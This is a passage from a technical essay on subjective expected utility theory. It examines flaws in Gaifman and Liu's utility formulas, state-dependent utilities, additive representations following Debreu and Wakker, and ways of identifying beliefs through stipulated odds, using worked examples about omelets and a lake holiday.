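The 2018 paper uses a different rule. When (x, A, w) is no better than b, Gaifman and Liu look for the most probable event B inside A such that (b, B, w) is no better than (x, A, w), and divide its probability by P(A). Since B lies inside A, the result cannot exceed 1. The rule gives the second cook's omelet a utility of 1, the same as the first cook's, instead of 1.8.

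A second rule covers the case where (x, A, w) is better than b itself, so that no bet is good enough to match it. It uses the most probable event B inside A such that x on B, with w elsewhere, is no better than b. The utility is then

u(x) = 1 / (P(B) · P(A)).

Suppose that x has a utility of 4 and A has probability 1/2. Then B has probability 1/4, because 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1/4 × 1/2) = 8. Since B is inside A, the correct utility is 1/P(B) = 4. The formula would be correct if B were independent of A, because an independent event with probability 1/2 would give x probability 1/4, and 1 / (1/2 × 1/2) = 4. The journal version and the authors' own copy both print this formula.

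The corresponding rule from 2015 has a related fault, because it can give the same act different utilities. If f is better than b, Gaifman and Liu choose an event E such that f on E, with w elsewhere, is as good as b, and they set U(f) = 1/P(E). Suppose f yields the outcome with utility 4 on A and w elsewhere, so that its expected utility is 2. If E is a part of A with probability 1/4, then U(f) = 4. Adding all the states outside A to E leaves the combined act unchanged, since f yields w there anyway, but it raises P(E) to 3/4 and lowers U(f) to 4/3.

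Both faults have the same repair. Shrink A to a smaller event Q on which x is no better than a bet can match, and then look for the matching event anywhere among the states:

if (x, Q, w) ∼ (b, E, w), then u(x) = P(E) / P(Q).

When Q has probability 1/8, the outcome with utility 4 contributes 4 × 1/8 = 1/2. The matching bet therefore has probability 1/2, and dividing that by 1/8 gives back the utility, 4. For an outcome x worse than w, the act gives b outside Q instead of w. If this act matches a bet with probability p, then u(x) = 1 − (1 − p)/P(Q).

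P6 ensures that a small enough Q exists, even though P6 mentions only outcomes that have constant acts. Choose A so that some event D outside it is not null. Let f yield x on A, b on D and w elsewhere, and let g be the same except that it yields w on D, so f ≻ g. By P6, we can divide the states into finitely many events such that f stays better than g even if we change f to yield b throughout any one of them. Pick one of these events that overlaps A in an event Q that is not null, and change f to yield b on that event. Both acts still yield x on the rest of A, so by P2 we can replace x with w there in both and keep the preference. The changed f is now a bet on b, and g is now (x, Q, w). Since b for sure is at least as good as any such bet, b ≻ (x, Q, w).

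The rest of the proof also works on small events. It divides the states into pieces small enough that bets can match both acts on each piece, compares the acts there, and uses P2 to combine the results. So the faulty formulas do not refute the theorem, but computing utilities from them would give wrong numbers for every outcome preferred to the better constant.

### One utility or many

The more serious difficulty is whether u(x) depends on the event used to measure it. In the 2015 theorem the utility function has two arguments, an event and an outcome, and f ≽ g if and only if the sum of

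P(f yields x) · u(the event on which f yields x, x)

over the outcomes of f is at least the corresponding sum for g. Gaifman and Liu are not consistent about how to read this. Their main text says that the value depends only on the outcome whenever the event has positive probability. A footnote says that it depends on the states, and allows an agent to prefer one of two acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. In 2018 they settle on one utility per feasible outcome and drop the event from the formula.

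An example confirms the footnote's claim about what the postulates allow. Let s be the freshness of the sixth egg, uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. At s = 0 the egg is rotten and a six-egg omelet is impossible, so the omelet has no constant act. At any other s the omelet is worth s, on a scale where $0 is worth 0 and $20 is worth 1. The cook ranks by expected value all simple acts whose outcomes are the omelet, $0 or $20 and that never give the omelet at s = 0.

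This cook satisfies P1, P2, P5 and P6. She also satisfies P3 and P4, which apply only to outcomes with constant acts and therefore only to the two sums of money. Her cash bets show that she considers the lower and upper halves of the freshness scale equally probable. An act that gives her the omelet when s is in the lower half and $0 otherwise is worth 1/8, and dividing by the probability of 1/2 gives the omelet a utility of 0.25. An act that gives her the omelet when s is in the upper half and $0 otherwise is worth 3/8, which gives the omelet a utility of 0.75. If the omelet had a single utility c, both acts would have an expected utility of c/2 and she would be indifferent, but she prefers the second. The 2018 theorem therefore does not follow from its stated assumptions. Making the omelet impossible over a wider range of freshness would change the two utilities but would not make them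 equal.

In Savage's system, P4 would exclude this cook. If the omelet had a constant act, she would have to rank bets that pay $20 if she wins and the omelet if she loses. She would rather win such a bet when s is in the lower half, since the omelet she gives up there is worth less. With $0 as the losing prize, she doesn't care which half she bets on, so her preference between the halves would depend on the prizes, which P4 forbids. By removing the omelet's constant act, Gaifman and Liu also remove the only postulate that kept the omelet's value the same across states.

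A further axiom can take over this task without bringing back impossible acts:

If A and B are equally probable, and x can occur throughout both, then (x, A, w) ∼ (x, B, w).

Under this axiom, the value of (x, A, w) depends only on P(A). Values also add up over disjoint events, so the value is proportional to P(A), and dividing by P(A) gives the same number for every A. The axiom, which the cook violates, compares an outcome only across states where the outcome can occur, so one can test it using only possible acts.

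One could instead describe her outcomes more fully, by sorting omelets into grades of freshness. With ten grades, two omelets of the same grade differ in value by at most 0.1, and a single number for each grade is never off by more than that. The method fails if every degree of freshness counts as a separate outcome. Each omelet would then occur in only one state, which has probability zero, so none of them would be feasible. Breaking the egg into the bowl would also have infinitely many outcomes and would no longer be a simple act.

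The 2015 version needs no such repair, but its utilities are less useful for prediction. From the omelet's average value of 0.5 over the whole range, we cannot infer that it is worth 0.25 in the lower half. The only constraint linking the values is that the value for a union of disjoint events must equal the probability-weighted average of the values for those events. This does not affect the probabilities, which come from the cash bets alone, so an observer can learn how likely this cook thinks a fresh egg is without first working out how much an omelet is worth to her.

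### Doing with countably many events

The 2018 paper also does without Savage's assumption about countable unions of events, and Gaifman and Liu describe this as the harder of their two results.

Savage needs to divide the states into n nearly equal parts for arbitrarily large n, and he does so by repeated halving. To halve an event, he first splits it into two parts and a remainder, such that neither part is more probable than the other part and the remainder together. He then repeatedly moves pieces of the remainder into the two parts, so that each new remainder is at most half as probable as the one before. The remainder may not vanish in finitely many steps, so he needs countable unions to join infinitely many pieces into two halves.

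Gaifman and Liu split the set of states into two main parts and a remainder, split each main part in the same way, and stop after a finite number k of levels, keeping the remainders. This gives 2ᵏ main parts and 2ᵏ − 1 remainders, and any main part together with all the remainders is at least as probable as any other main part. Their central theorem is that, for any non-null event, one can make the remainders together no more probable than that event, while the main parts only grow.

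So one can shrink the remainders until every main part contains 2ᵏ⁻¹ disjoint events, each at least as probable as all the remainders combined. Adding the remainders to any one main part then divides the states into 2ᵏ nearly equal parts. Any r + 1 of these parts are together at least as probable as any r others, because each of the r parts can exceed its counterpart by at most the remainders, and the extra part is large enough to make up all r differences. As k grows, these divisions determine the probability.

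The existence of a unique probability without countable unions was already known. Gaifman and Liu note that the condition they take from P6 combines two properties. An ordering of events is fine if, for any non-null event, the states can be divided into finitely many events, each less probable than that event. It is tight if, whenever E is more probable than F, a non-null event can be added to F with E still more probable. Wakker (1981), in *Agreeing Probability Measures for Comparative Probability Structures*, proved that every ordering with both properties has a probability that agrees with it. Others had often claimed this, but every proof Wakker had seen worked only with countable unions.

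Wakker also shows why fineness is not enough. In Wakker's example, the states are the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. The ordering ranks events by total length and breaks ties in favor of the event with more of its length below 1/2. It satisfies fineness, but it ranks the lower half above the upper half although they have the same length, and no probability agrees with it.

Without the tie-breaking rule, length itself is the probability, and the same example shows what is lost by giving up countable unions. Wakker's events are finite unions of intervals whose endpoints are rational numbers or √2/4. No event inside the interval from 0 to √2/4 has length √2/8, so none has exactly half the interval's probability. An act may therefore have no bet that exactly matches it. Gaifman and Liu instead use a limit, the highest probability that bets can approach without becoming better than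 the act.

Countable unions require at least as many events as there are real numbers. Gaifman and Liu state that, without them, one can start from a finite problem that satisfies P1 to P5 with two constant acts, and in which some probability agrees with the ranking of events. One can then split its states repeatedly until P6 holds, and end up with only countably many states and events. For the cooks, this means reading the spinner to more and more decimal places. One can even arrange that no event has a probability of exactly 1/n for any n greater than 1. Savage was surprised that P6 implied that one can divide the states into n equally probable events, because Bruno de Finetti and Bernard Koopman had each assumed this outright and P6 seemed more intuitive. The explanation is that P6 implies it only with the help of countable unions.

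### What the agent must still rank

Gaifman and Liu accept Savage's idealized person, who has unlimited powers of deduction, but don't require this person to rank impossible acts. The person must still rank a very large number of acts.

The cut-and-paste assumption still applies in full. If the cook can make a six-egg omelet and can take $20, she must also rank an act that combines these outcomes with a five-egg omelet. If the egg is good, the act yields the six-egg omelet when the spinner stops in the first third of the dial and $20 when it stops elsewhere. If the egg is rotten, it yields the five-egg omelet. She could get this combination only from someone who already knows whether the egg is good.

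P1 requires her to compare every pair of such acts. Having fewer acts makes this easier, but the spinner alone supplies infinitely many. P6 must also hold. Without fine events, the method often yields only bounds. For example, the first cook's cash bets on the egg showed only that she thought it was probably good.

Each of the two constant outcomes must also have the same utility in every state. The postulates ensure only that the agent prefers the better one in every state. If $20 is worth twice as much to her when the egg is good, her bets will make "good" look more probable than she thinks it is, for the same reason that the husband who enjoys money less without his wife seemed too confident that she would survive. So we still have to confirm that utility doesn't vary with the state, but only for two outcomes instead of all of them.

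### Coherence between acts and outcomes

Cassese's *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) proves a theorem with a smaller set of acts. It too uses two constant acts, b and w. Substituting b or w into any act on certain events must give another act, but other combinations of two acts need not be acts. These events are those on which some act, not necessarily the one being changed, yields an outcome above a chosen level of utility, and the complements of those events. Substituting b must be at least as good as substituting w. Cassese knew of no other paper that left some simple acts out of the ranking, but Gaifman and Liu also leave out those that put a state-tied outcome where it cannot occur.

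In exchange, Cassese takes more as given, namely a number V(f) for each act f and a number u(x) for each outcome x. He tests whether V and u fit together using what he calls psychological gambles, after the tacit bets people make with themselves about how a result will compare with their expectations. A gamble θ assigns finitely many acts nonnegative weights that sum to at most 1. Its value in advance is the sum of θ(f) · V(f), and its value in state s is the sum of θ(f) · u(f(s)). V and u are coherent if any gamble worth at least as much as another in every state is also worth at least as much in advance.

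The cook with eggs of varying freshness fails this test. Suppose u assigns her omelet the value c, between 0 and 1. When s is above 0 and below 1/2, one gamble gives her the omelet, and another puts weight c on $20 and the rest on $0. Both give $0 in all other states. The two gambles have equal values in every state, so they must be worth the same in advance. The first is worth 1/8 and the second c/2, so c must be 0.25. The same comparison for the upper half requires c to be 0.75, so her V is incoherent with every such u. Cassese's definition of coherence includes what Gaifman and Liu's 2018 theorem leaves out.

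His main theorem is that V and u are coherent if and only if there is a probability m such that, for every act f,

V(f) = the expected value of u(f) under m + Φ(u(f)).

Φ is a linear term that is never negative when u(f) is never negative, and it is zero whenever the utilities of an act's outcomes are bounded. It is therefore zero for every simple act, so V is ordinary expected utility for those acts. Cassese compares Φ to a bubble in a financial market, because it is value an act has beyond that of its bounded parts. He also shows that Φ is zero for all acts under a continuity condition. Both m and Φ are unique. The theorem does not need P6, because V already supplies the numbers that Savage has to derive from finely divided events.

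An observer who knows only how an agent ranks acts is not given V, and many numerical scales fit the same ranking. A second theorem gives the condition under which at least one of these scales is coherent with u. This condition closely resembles the condition in finance that nobody can make a riskless profit. Cassese also considers people who find complicated gambles hard to evaluate. If coherence holds only for the simplest gambles, then V is the lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities, as it would be for a cautious person unsure which probability to use.

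Both theorems still take u as an input. Cassese suggests that V might describe an agent who chooses acts and u a principal who judges the agent by the results. A principal who assumed that the second cook had the first cook's utilities would find an inconsistency. The bet of $20 on a good egg implies that m("good") is 0.5, so a six-egg omelet with utility 1 should contribute 0.5, but the cook values it at 0.9. Either the assumed utilities are wrong for this cook or he does not maximize expected utility, and the principal can't tell which from the mismatch.

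## Utilities that differ from state to state

We need constant acts only to separate an agent's probabilities from its utilities. If we leave the two combined, we can represent the agent's preferences without constant acts. Each state then has its own set of outcomes, and the agent never has to evaluate an outcome in a state where that outcome is impossible.

As before, let W(s) be the set of outcomes that can occur in state s. The acts are all the functions that assign to each state an outcome from that state's own set. In the omelet example, these are the nine acts that cut-and-paste generates. We look for an additive representation, which consists of a function Vₛ for each state s such that

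f ≽ g if and only if V₁(f(1)) + … + Vₙ(f(n)) ≥ V₁(g(1)) + … + Vₙ(g(n)).

Vₛ(x) is what x contributes to an act's value when x occurs in state s. It depends on how good x is in that state and how probable the state is.

### Debreu's theorem

Anscombe and Aumann obtained a sum of this kind by mixing lotteries with known odds. The economist Gerard Debreu obtained one without lotteries in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959). Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proves a slightly more general version, which has two conditions on the set of acts:

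- There are finitely many states, and at least three of them are not null.
- Each W(s) is connected, meaning roughly that it has no gaps. The sums of money between $0 and $20 form a connected set, but a list of three kinds of omelet does not.

Given these, the preferences have an additive representation with continuous functions Vₛ if and only if they meet three more conditions:

- They are complete and transitive (Savage's P1).
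- They are continuous, so that a small enough change in an act's outcomes never reverses a strict preference.
- They are independent across states (Savage's P2).

The functions Vₛ are nearly unique. As Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, state the result, other functions Wₛ represent the same preferences if and only if

Wₛ = τₛ + σVₛ for every state s,

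where σ is a positive number that is the same for all states and τₛ is a constant that may differ from state to state.

For example, a woman is planning a day at a lake in the mountains, where it will be snowy, windy or calm. She can ski only if there is snow, sail only if there is wind, and row only if it is calm. For each kind of weather she books between one and nine hours of the matching sport. An act is a plan (x, y, z), with x hours of skiing if it snows, y hours of sailing if it is windy and z hours of rowing if it is calm. No outcome is possible in more than one state, so there are no constant acts. Suppose she ranks plans by

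3x + 2y + 6√z.

We can recover these contributions from her choices. With the sailing held fixed, she is indifferent between 3 hours of skiing with 1 hour of rowing and 1 hour of skiing with 4 hours of rowing, since both contribute 15. She is also indifferent between 3 hours of skiing with 4 of rowing and 1 of skiing with 9 of rowing, since both contribute 21. In each case, the extra rowing makes up for losing the same two hours of skiing, so the step from 1 to 4 hours of rowing is worth as much to her as the step from 4 to 9. Smaller changes in the skiing divide the scale for rowing more finely, and we can measure skiing and sailing in the same way.

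The third state makes this procedure reliable. P2 implies that her trade-offs between skiing and rowing don't depend on how much sailing she has booked, and that we would find the same equal steps by using sailing as the yardstick. With only two states, P2 implies much less, namely that her ranking of outcomes in one state doesn't depend on the outcome in the other. An additive representation then requires a further condition, such as the Thomsen condition:

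If (a, t) ∼ (b, s) and (b, u) ∼ (c, t), then (a, u) ∼ (c, s).

If we add up the contributions on each side of the first two indifferences and cancel the terms for b and t, we get the third. The condition also has a geometric meaning. Suppose we plot the outcomes in one state along a horizontal axis and those in the other along a vertical axis. An additive representation exists if we can stretch the two axes until all the indifference curves are parallel straight lines. Debreu based his proof on a result by Thomsen about three families of parallel lines in a plane.

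The cook has only two states, but a coin toss would divide them into four. A greater obstacle is that each state has only three outcomes. Debreu's theorem would apply to him if the omelets could be of any size. Wakker prefers an approach by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, which replaces connectedness and continuity with a solvability condition and an Archimedean condition, much like those Abdellaoui and Wakker later used in place of P6. This approach covers every case that Debreu's does and some others, but it still requires a rich supply of outcomes.

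### Any probabilities will fit

To turn the contributions into expected utilities, choose any positive probabilities q₁, …, qₙ that add up to 1, and define the utility of x in state s as

uₛ(x) = Vₛ(x) / qₛ.

Multiplying by qₛ gives back Vₛ(x), so an act's expected utility doesn't depend on which probabilities we chose. This is why the two cooks could rank all nine acts in the same order. Here are two of the many ways to interpret the woman's plans.

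| | Snow | Wind | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 3x | 2y | 6√z |
| Probability, first interpretation | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Utility, first interpretation | 6x | 8y | 24√z |
| Probability, second interpretation | 1/10 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Utility, second interpretation | 30x | 5y | 12√z |

The plan (4, 3, 1) has an expected utility of 1/2 × 24 + 1/4 × 24 + 1/4 × 24 = 24 on the first interpretation and 1/10 × 120 + 2/5 × 15 + 1/2 × 12 = 24 on the second. On both, (2, 3, 4) also comes to 24 and (1, 6, 4) comes to 27. The two interpretations give every plan the same expected utility, but they describe very different people. The first woman thinks snow is as likely as not and would get a little more from an hour of sailing than from an hour of skiing. The second thinks snow is unlikely but values an hour of skiing six times as much as an hour of sailing.

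Wakker and Zank conclude that only the products of probability and utility are meaningful. The problem also arises for agents with constant acts. Baccelli points out that one could assign the same probabilities to everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms, for example by treating all states as equally probable, and attribute all the differences in their behavior to utility.

Choices do not even show which states an agent considers possible. If the woman were indifferent to how many hours of rowing she had booked, it could be because she is certain that it won't be calm, or because she gets the same enjoyment from any amount of rowing. Baccelli shows that a state that matters to the agent's choices must have a probability above zero, while a state that doesn't matter can have any probability below one.

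The utilities are better determined than the probabilities. On both interpretations, the step from 1 to 4 hours of rowing is worth as much as the step from 4 to 9. Baccelli observes that utility differences within a non-null state keep the same order whatever probabilities we choose, and that most decision theorists think measuring utility means finding this order and nothing more. Some comparisons between states are also fixed. For example, an extra hour of skiing if it snows makes up for losing an hour and a half of sailing if it is windy. But we cannot tell how much of this trade-off is due to her love of skiing and how much to her expectation of snow.

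Watching the agent learn also does not reveal which interpretation is correct. Suppose she hears a forecast of snow, which has a probability of 0.8 if it is going to snow and 0.2 otherwise. Wakker and Zank show that an additive representation can be updated directly, by multiplying each state's contribution by the probability of the evidence in that state. The plan (4, 3, 1) is now worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 12, and (2, 3, 4) is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 8.4. She was indifferent between them before the forecast and now prefers (4, 3, 1). Bayes' theorem raises the probability of snow to 80 percent under the first interpretation and to about 31 percent under the second, but both predict the same change in her preferences. By comparing her choices before and after the forecast, an observer could work out how strongly she takes it to favor snow over wind, but not how probable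 she thought snow was beforehand.

Some theorists see no problem here, since predicting choices among acts does not require a unique probability. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, replies that people often want to know someone's beliefs for other reasons, as Mrs. Smith might before her operation. An investor may ask a real estate expert about future house prices to guide her own investments, without caring whether the expert will buy a house.

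### Two currencies

Constant acts do not settle the question, even where they exist. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed this with an example in which an agent can be paid in either of two currencies and the exchange rate depends on the state. In a later paper by Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld, one unit of the second currency is worth half a unit of the first in state 1 and two units of the first in state 2.

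Suppose that the agent can exchange money freely, that its utility is proportional to the amount it receives, and that it is indifferent between receiving one unit of the first currency only in state 1 and receiving it only in state 2. If a fixed sum in the first currency counts as a constant outcome, the two states are equally probable. One unit of the second currency is worth half a unit of the first in state 1 and two units in state 2, so the agent values receiving it in state 2 four times as much. If a fixed sum in the second currency counts as constant instead, states 1 and 2 have probabilities 1/5 and 4/5.

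The agent's preferences are the same throughout and satisfy P3 and P4 in either currency. If the exchange rate varied with the state, an observer who used cash bets to measure the agent's beliefs, as in the theorem with two constant acts, would get different probabilities in dollars and in yen. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) therefore calls the assumption that constant acts have constant utility a convention.

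For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the choice of currency affects only how the problem is described. Schervish and colleagues' later paper has an example in which the currency could change the decision under the minimax rule, which uses no probabilities and selects the decision whose worst possible loss is smallest. In the first currency, decision a costs 0.5 units in state 1 and 2 units in state 2, while decision b costs 1 unit in either state, so the rule selects b. In the second currency, a costs 1 unit in either state, while b costs 2 units in state 1 and 0.5 units in state 2, so the rule selects a. Each decision is a constant act in one of the currencies, and the rule selects whichever one is constant in the currency used.

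Expected losses do not have this problem. In the first currency, with equal probabilities, the expected loss is 1.25 for a and 1 for b. In the second, with probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5, it is 1 for a and 0.8 for b. Decision b is better in both because the change in the probabilities exactly offsets the change in the losses.

### Infinitely many states

Debreu's theorem covers only finitely many states, while Savage's requires infinitely many. One might simply replace the sum with an integral, but an integral needs a measure on the states, and here the preferences don't supply a probability to serve as one. Wakker and Zank solve this by attaching contributions to events. For each event A there is a function V_A that assigns a value to what an act does on A. If one divides the states into any finite collection of events A₁, …, Aₖ, the value of the whole act is

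V(f) = V_{A₁}(f on A₁) + … + V_{Aₖ}(f on Aₖ).

The theorem assumes that outcomes are real numbers, such as sums of money, and that acts are bounded. It also assumes that any non-null event can be divided into two non-null parts, that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that more money is strictly better on any non-null event. The sure-thing principle need only hold for simple acts. The proof applies the finite result to each way of dividing the states, then approximates every other act from above and below by simple acts, much as in the definition of an integral.

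The continuity condition is stronger than in the finite case. It requires preferences to respect limits whenever the payoffs of a sequence of acts converge at the same rate in all states. Wakker and Zank give an example of what can happen without it. Suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the agent values each simple act at its average payoff. One can extend this valuation to all acts so that the sure-thing principle holds but an act that pays 1 + s in state s has a value of −1, so the agent prefers a payoff of 0 to an act that pays at least 1 in every state.

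Wakker and Zank describe their axioms as Savage's with P4 dropped. Mr. Smith's bets on his wife's operation violate P4, but he can satisfy Wakker and Zank's axioms because he prefers more money to less whether she lives or dies. An agent that wanted more money in some states and less in others could not satisfy them. Under a stronger continuity condition, one can also write the value of an act as an integral of state-dependent utilities. But one can replace the measure with any other that has the same null events, if one adjusts the utilities to match. Wakker and Zank therefore regard the measure as a mathematical convenience with no empirical content of its own.

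Their proof does use constant acts, because it assigns a value to each act by finding a sum of money that is equally good. But the utility of a sum may vary with the state, so these acts don't have to be constant in Savage's sense. The number 4 could stand for four hours of skiing in one state and four hours of sailing in another. The proof only requires that one can number the outcomes in each state from worse to better so that the other conditions hold.

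Hill (2010), in *An additively separable representation in the Savage framework*, drops P3 as well as P4, allows the set of outcomes to be finite, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for his representation. An act can be treated as a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and the outcome the act yields there. Hill's representation uses a measure on the set of all such pairs, and the value of an act is an integral over the act's own pairs. This covers the woman in Savage's picnic example, who prefers the bathing suit in some states and the tennis racket in others. As Hill remarks in a 2007 version of the paper, the result applies before probability and utility have been separated. It keeps Savage's framework, in which acts assign outcomes from a single set to all states, so it was not designed to exclude impossible pairs such as a rotten egg and a six-egg omelet.

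### When some combinations are missing

All of these theorems require the agent to rank every way of combining the outcomes available in each state, but the cook can carry out only three of his nine acts. Suppose instead that we have only a complete ranking of an arbitrary finite set of acts. Wakker credits Scott (1964) and Tversky (1964) with finding the conditions under which such a ranking has an additive representation.

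The conditions concern pairs of lists. Let f₁, …, fₘ and g₁, …, gₘ be two lists of acts from the set, in which an act may appear more than once. The lists balance if, in every state, they yield the same outcomes the same number of times. The cancellation condition is then:

If two lists balance and fᵢ ≽ gᵢ for every i, then fᵢ ∼ gᵢ for every i.

The condition is necessary. If the lists balance, the acts' contributions add up to the same total in both, so the first list cannot be at least as good as the second at every position and strictly better at one.

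The condition is also sufficient. An additive representation is a solution to a finite system of linear equations and inequalities in which the unknowns are the numbers Vₛ(x), each indifference gives an equation, and each strict preference gives an inequality. If the system has no solution, a standard theorem of linear algebra implies that some of the equations and inequalities can be multiplied by whole numbers and added so that all the unknowns cancel, leaving the contradiction 0 > 0. Listing each act as many times as it was counted in the sum gives two lists that violate the condition.

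Transitivity and P2 are special cases of this condition. If f ≽ g, g ≽ h and h ≻ f, then the lists f, g, h and g, h, f balance, and the preferences violate the condition. P2 corresponds to certain lists of length two. Longer lists impose further requirements. A third cook, for example, has the following preferences among the nine acts.

| He prefers this act | to this one |
|---|---|
| Good: six-egg omelet. Rotten: five-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Good: six-egg omelet, saucer to wash. Rotten: five-egg omelet |
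| Good: six-egg omelet, saucer to wash. Rotten: no omelet, five good eggs lost | Good: five-egg omelet, one good egg lost. Rotten: five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Good: five-egg omelet, one good egg lost. Rotten: five-egg omelet | Good: six-egg omelet. Rotten: no omelet, five good eggs lost |

Each of the six outcomes appears once in the left column and once in the right, so any additive representation would give the two columns the same total. But he strictly prefers the act on the left in every row, so no such representation exists. In the last row, he prefers throwing the egg away to breaking it into the bowl, which is sensible on its own. One can extend the three preferences to a complete and transitive ranking of all nine acts that satisfies P2, so an observer who tested only P1 and P2 would find nothing wrong.

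Because the lists can be any length, the condition amounts to an infinite series of axioms, and Wakker notes that there is no straightforward way to test them all. For a particular finite set of acts, however, a computer can look directly for a solution to the system.

The condition is easier to satisfy when there are fewer acts. The three acts in Savage's original table have no outcomes in common, so two lists of these acts can balance only if they contain the same acts the same number of times. Every complete and transitive ranking of the three acts therefore has an additive representation, and finding one shows only that the cook's preferences are transitive.

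The ranking of acts also determines the contributions much less precisely than in Debreu's theorem. Consider the first cook, who is 90 percent sure that the egg is good. The three outcomes in the "good" column contribute 9, 8.1 and 4.5 to the value of her acts, and those in the "rotten" column contribute 0, 0.5 and 0.6. If we replace 8.1 with 5.5, she still ranks all nine acts in the same order. With the original numbers, having a saucer to wash lowers the value by 0.9, and going from that outcome to a five-egg omelet with a good egg lost lowers it by another 3.6. With the new numbers, the drops are 3.5 and 1. So we can't tell from her ranking which of the two steps is worse, even before we try to separate her beliefs from her tastes. Debreu's theorem avoids this problem because each state has a continuous range of outcomes, which makes it possible to compare differences exactly.

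Even infinitely many acts may not be enough if some combinations of outcomes are missing, as they are when the woman at the lake has only a certain number of hours in total. Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993), in *From local to global additive representation*, study such sets of acts. They assume that every act in the set can be varied slightly in all states at once, and that three kinds of sets are connected: the whole set of acts, the acts that share a given outcome in a given state, and the acts that are exactly as good as a given act. Under these assumptions, if an additive representation exists in the neighborhood of each act, these local representations combine into one for the whole set, which is unique to the same degree as Debreu's.

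When these assumptions fail, an agent's preferences can satisfy P2 but violate the Thomsen condition. In one example with three states, the third outcome is always 2 in part of the set. There the agent is indifferent between (1.0, 1.3, 2) and (1.1, 1.1, 2), and between (1.1, 1.5, 2) and (1.2, 1.3, 2). The Thomsen condition then requires indifference between (1.0, 1.5, 2) and (1.2, 1.1, 2), but the agent is not indifferent between them. P2 doesn't rule this out because, with the third outcome fixed, it restricts preferences in this part of the set no more than it would with two states. If the set falls into separate pieces, the contributions may also be further from unique than in Debreu's theorem.

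Wakker's *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets* describes another difficulty, with the best and worst acts in a set. Suppose an agent ranks pairs of positive amounts by their product. The contributions are then the logarithms of the two amounts. Now add the pair (0, 0) as the worst act, without adding any other pair that contains a zero. Its contributions would have to sum to less than every negative number, so no additive representation with finite values exists.

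Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, keeps every set of contributions that fits the choices of an agent that has compared only some acts. He assumes finitely many states and outcomes, acts that yield lotteries with known odds, and a best and a worst constant act. The agent prefers one act to another exactly when every set in this collection ranks the first at least as high as the second. The collection is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. If the agent's preferences follow from a finite list of comparisons, finitely many members determine all the others. A member need not split into a single probability and a single utility function.

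The same method shows that we can infer little from the choices Savage's cook can really make. Suppose we know only that she would rather break the egg into the bowl than into the saucer, and rather use the saucer than throw the egg away. Then for any other comparison among the nine acts, some sets of contributions that fit her choices favor one act and some favor the other. We cannot even predict that she would prefer a six-egg omelet to the same omelet with a saucer to wash, unless we assume it.

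## Extra evidence that fixes the probabilities

The two cooks rank all nine acts in the same order, but we can tell them apart by asking which act each prefers when supposing that the sixth egg is as likely to be rotten as good. Answering doesn't require either cook to imagine a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg. The first cook, who actually thinks the egg is 90 percent likely to be good, now prefers the saucer. Her expected utilities are 5 for breaking the egg into the bowl, 7 for the saucer and 5.5 for throwing it away. The second cook already thinks good and rotten equally likely, so his expected utilities are still 9, 8.6 and 5.1, and he still prefers the bowl.

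Even if an agent's utility varies with the state, we can recover its probabilities by observing more than its ordinary choices among acts. Proposals for doing this differ in the extra evidence they use and in what they assume without evidence.

### Preferences under stipulated odds

In 1983 Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind added the preferences an agent would have if the states had certain stipulated probabilities. Karni and Schmeidler also proved a stronger theorem, which Baccelli explains in three steps.

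1. The agent ranks ordinary acts whose outcomes are lotteries with known odds, as in Anscombe and Aumann's theorem. This gives an additive representation, with a contribution Vₛ(x) for each outcome x in each state s.
2. The agent ranks hypothetical lotteries, which assign stipulated probabilities to pairs such as "the egg is good and I get a six-egg omelet". By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, each pair then has a utility u(s, x), on one scale for all states.
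3. If the agent ranks lotteries within each state the same way in both settings, one can divide the contributions by the utilities to find the probabilities.

If x and y are two outcomes, one better than the other, that can occur in state s, then

P(s) is proportional to (Vₛ(x) − Vₛ(y)) / (u(s, x) − u(s, y)).

The formula can use different outcomes in each state, so it also works when outcomes are tied to states. If the egg is good, a six-egg omelet contributes 4.5 more to the value of an act, for either cook, than a five-egg omelet with a good egg lost. If the egg is rotten, a five-egg omelet contributes 0.6 more than the ruined eggs. The first cook's utility differences are 5 and 6, so her odds that the egg is good are 4.5/5 to 0.6/6, or 9 to 1. The second cook's differences are 9 and 1.2, so the odds are 4.5/9 to 0.6/1.2, or even.

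Hypothetical lotteries also help with states that don't affect the agent's choices. If the woman at the lake doesn't care how many hours of rowing she has booked, we can ask her to suppose that the day may well be calm. If she then cares, she must have given calm weather a probability of zero. If she still doesn't care, her preferences don't determine its probability.

The 1983 version compared only lotteries with the same stipulated probabilities for the states. Karni and Mongin proved, as Baccelli reports, that these comparisons do not identify beliefs uniquely. One danger is that the agent may not adopt the stipulated odds. Suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving and enjoys each dollar half as much without her. In his real bets, $100 if she lives is as good as $200 if she dies. When he is asked to suppose even odds, his hopes lead him to treat survival as twice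 as likely as death, so $100 if she lives now seems as good as $400 if she dies. An observer who believes he is using even odds will infer that a dollar is worth four times as much to him if she lives, and will wrongly conclude from his real bets that he gives her only a one-in-three chance.

Comparisons between lotteries with different odds would expose someone who always doubles the stated odds of survival, because his preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. This condition requires that mixing two options with a third in the same proportion never reverses their order.

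But these comparisons are the hardest to interpret. Baccelli points out that when two lotteries share the same odds, a preference between them can at least describe what the agent would choose if it had those beliefs. When the odds differ, there is no such choice, because an agent acts on one set of beliefs at a time. Mr. Smith surely prefers "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "$0 and the operation has failed", but he could never choose between them, because his wife is certain to live in one and certain to die in the other.

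### Acts defined on a single event

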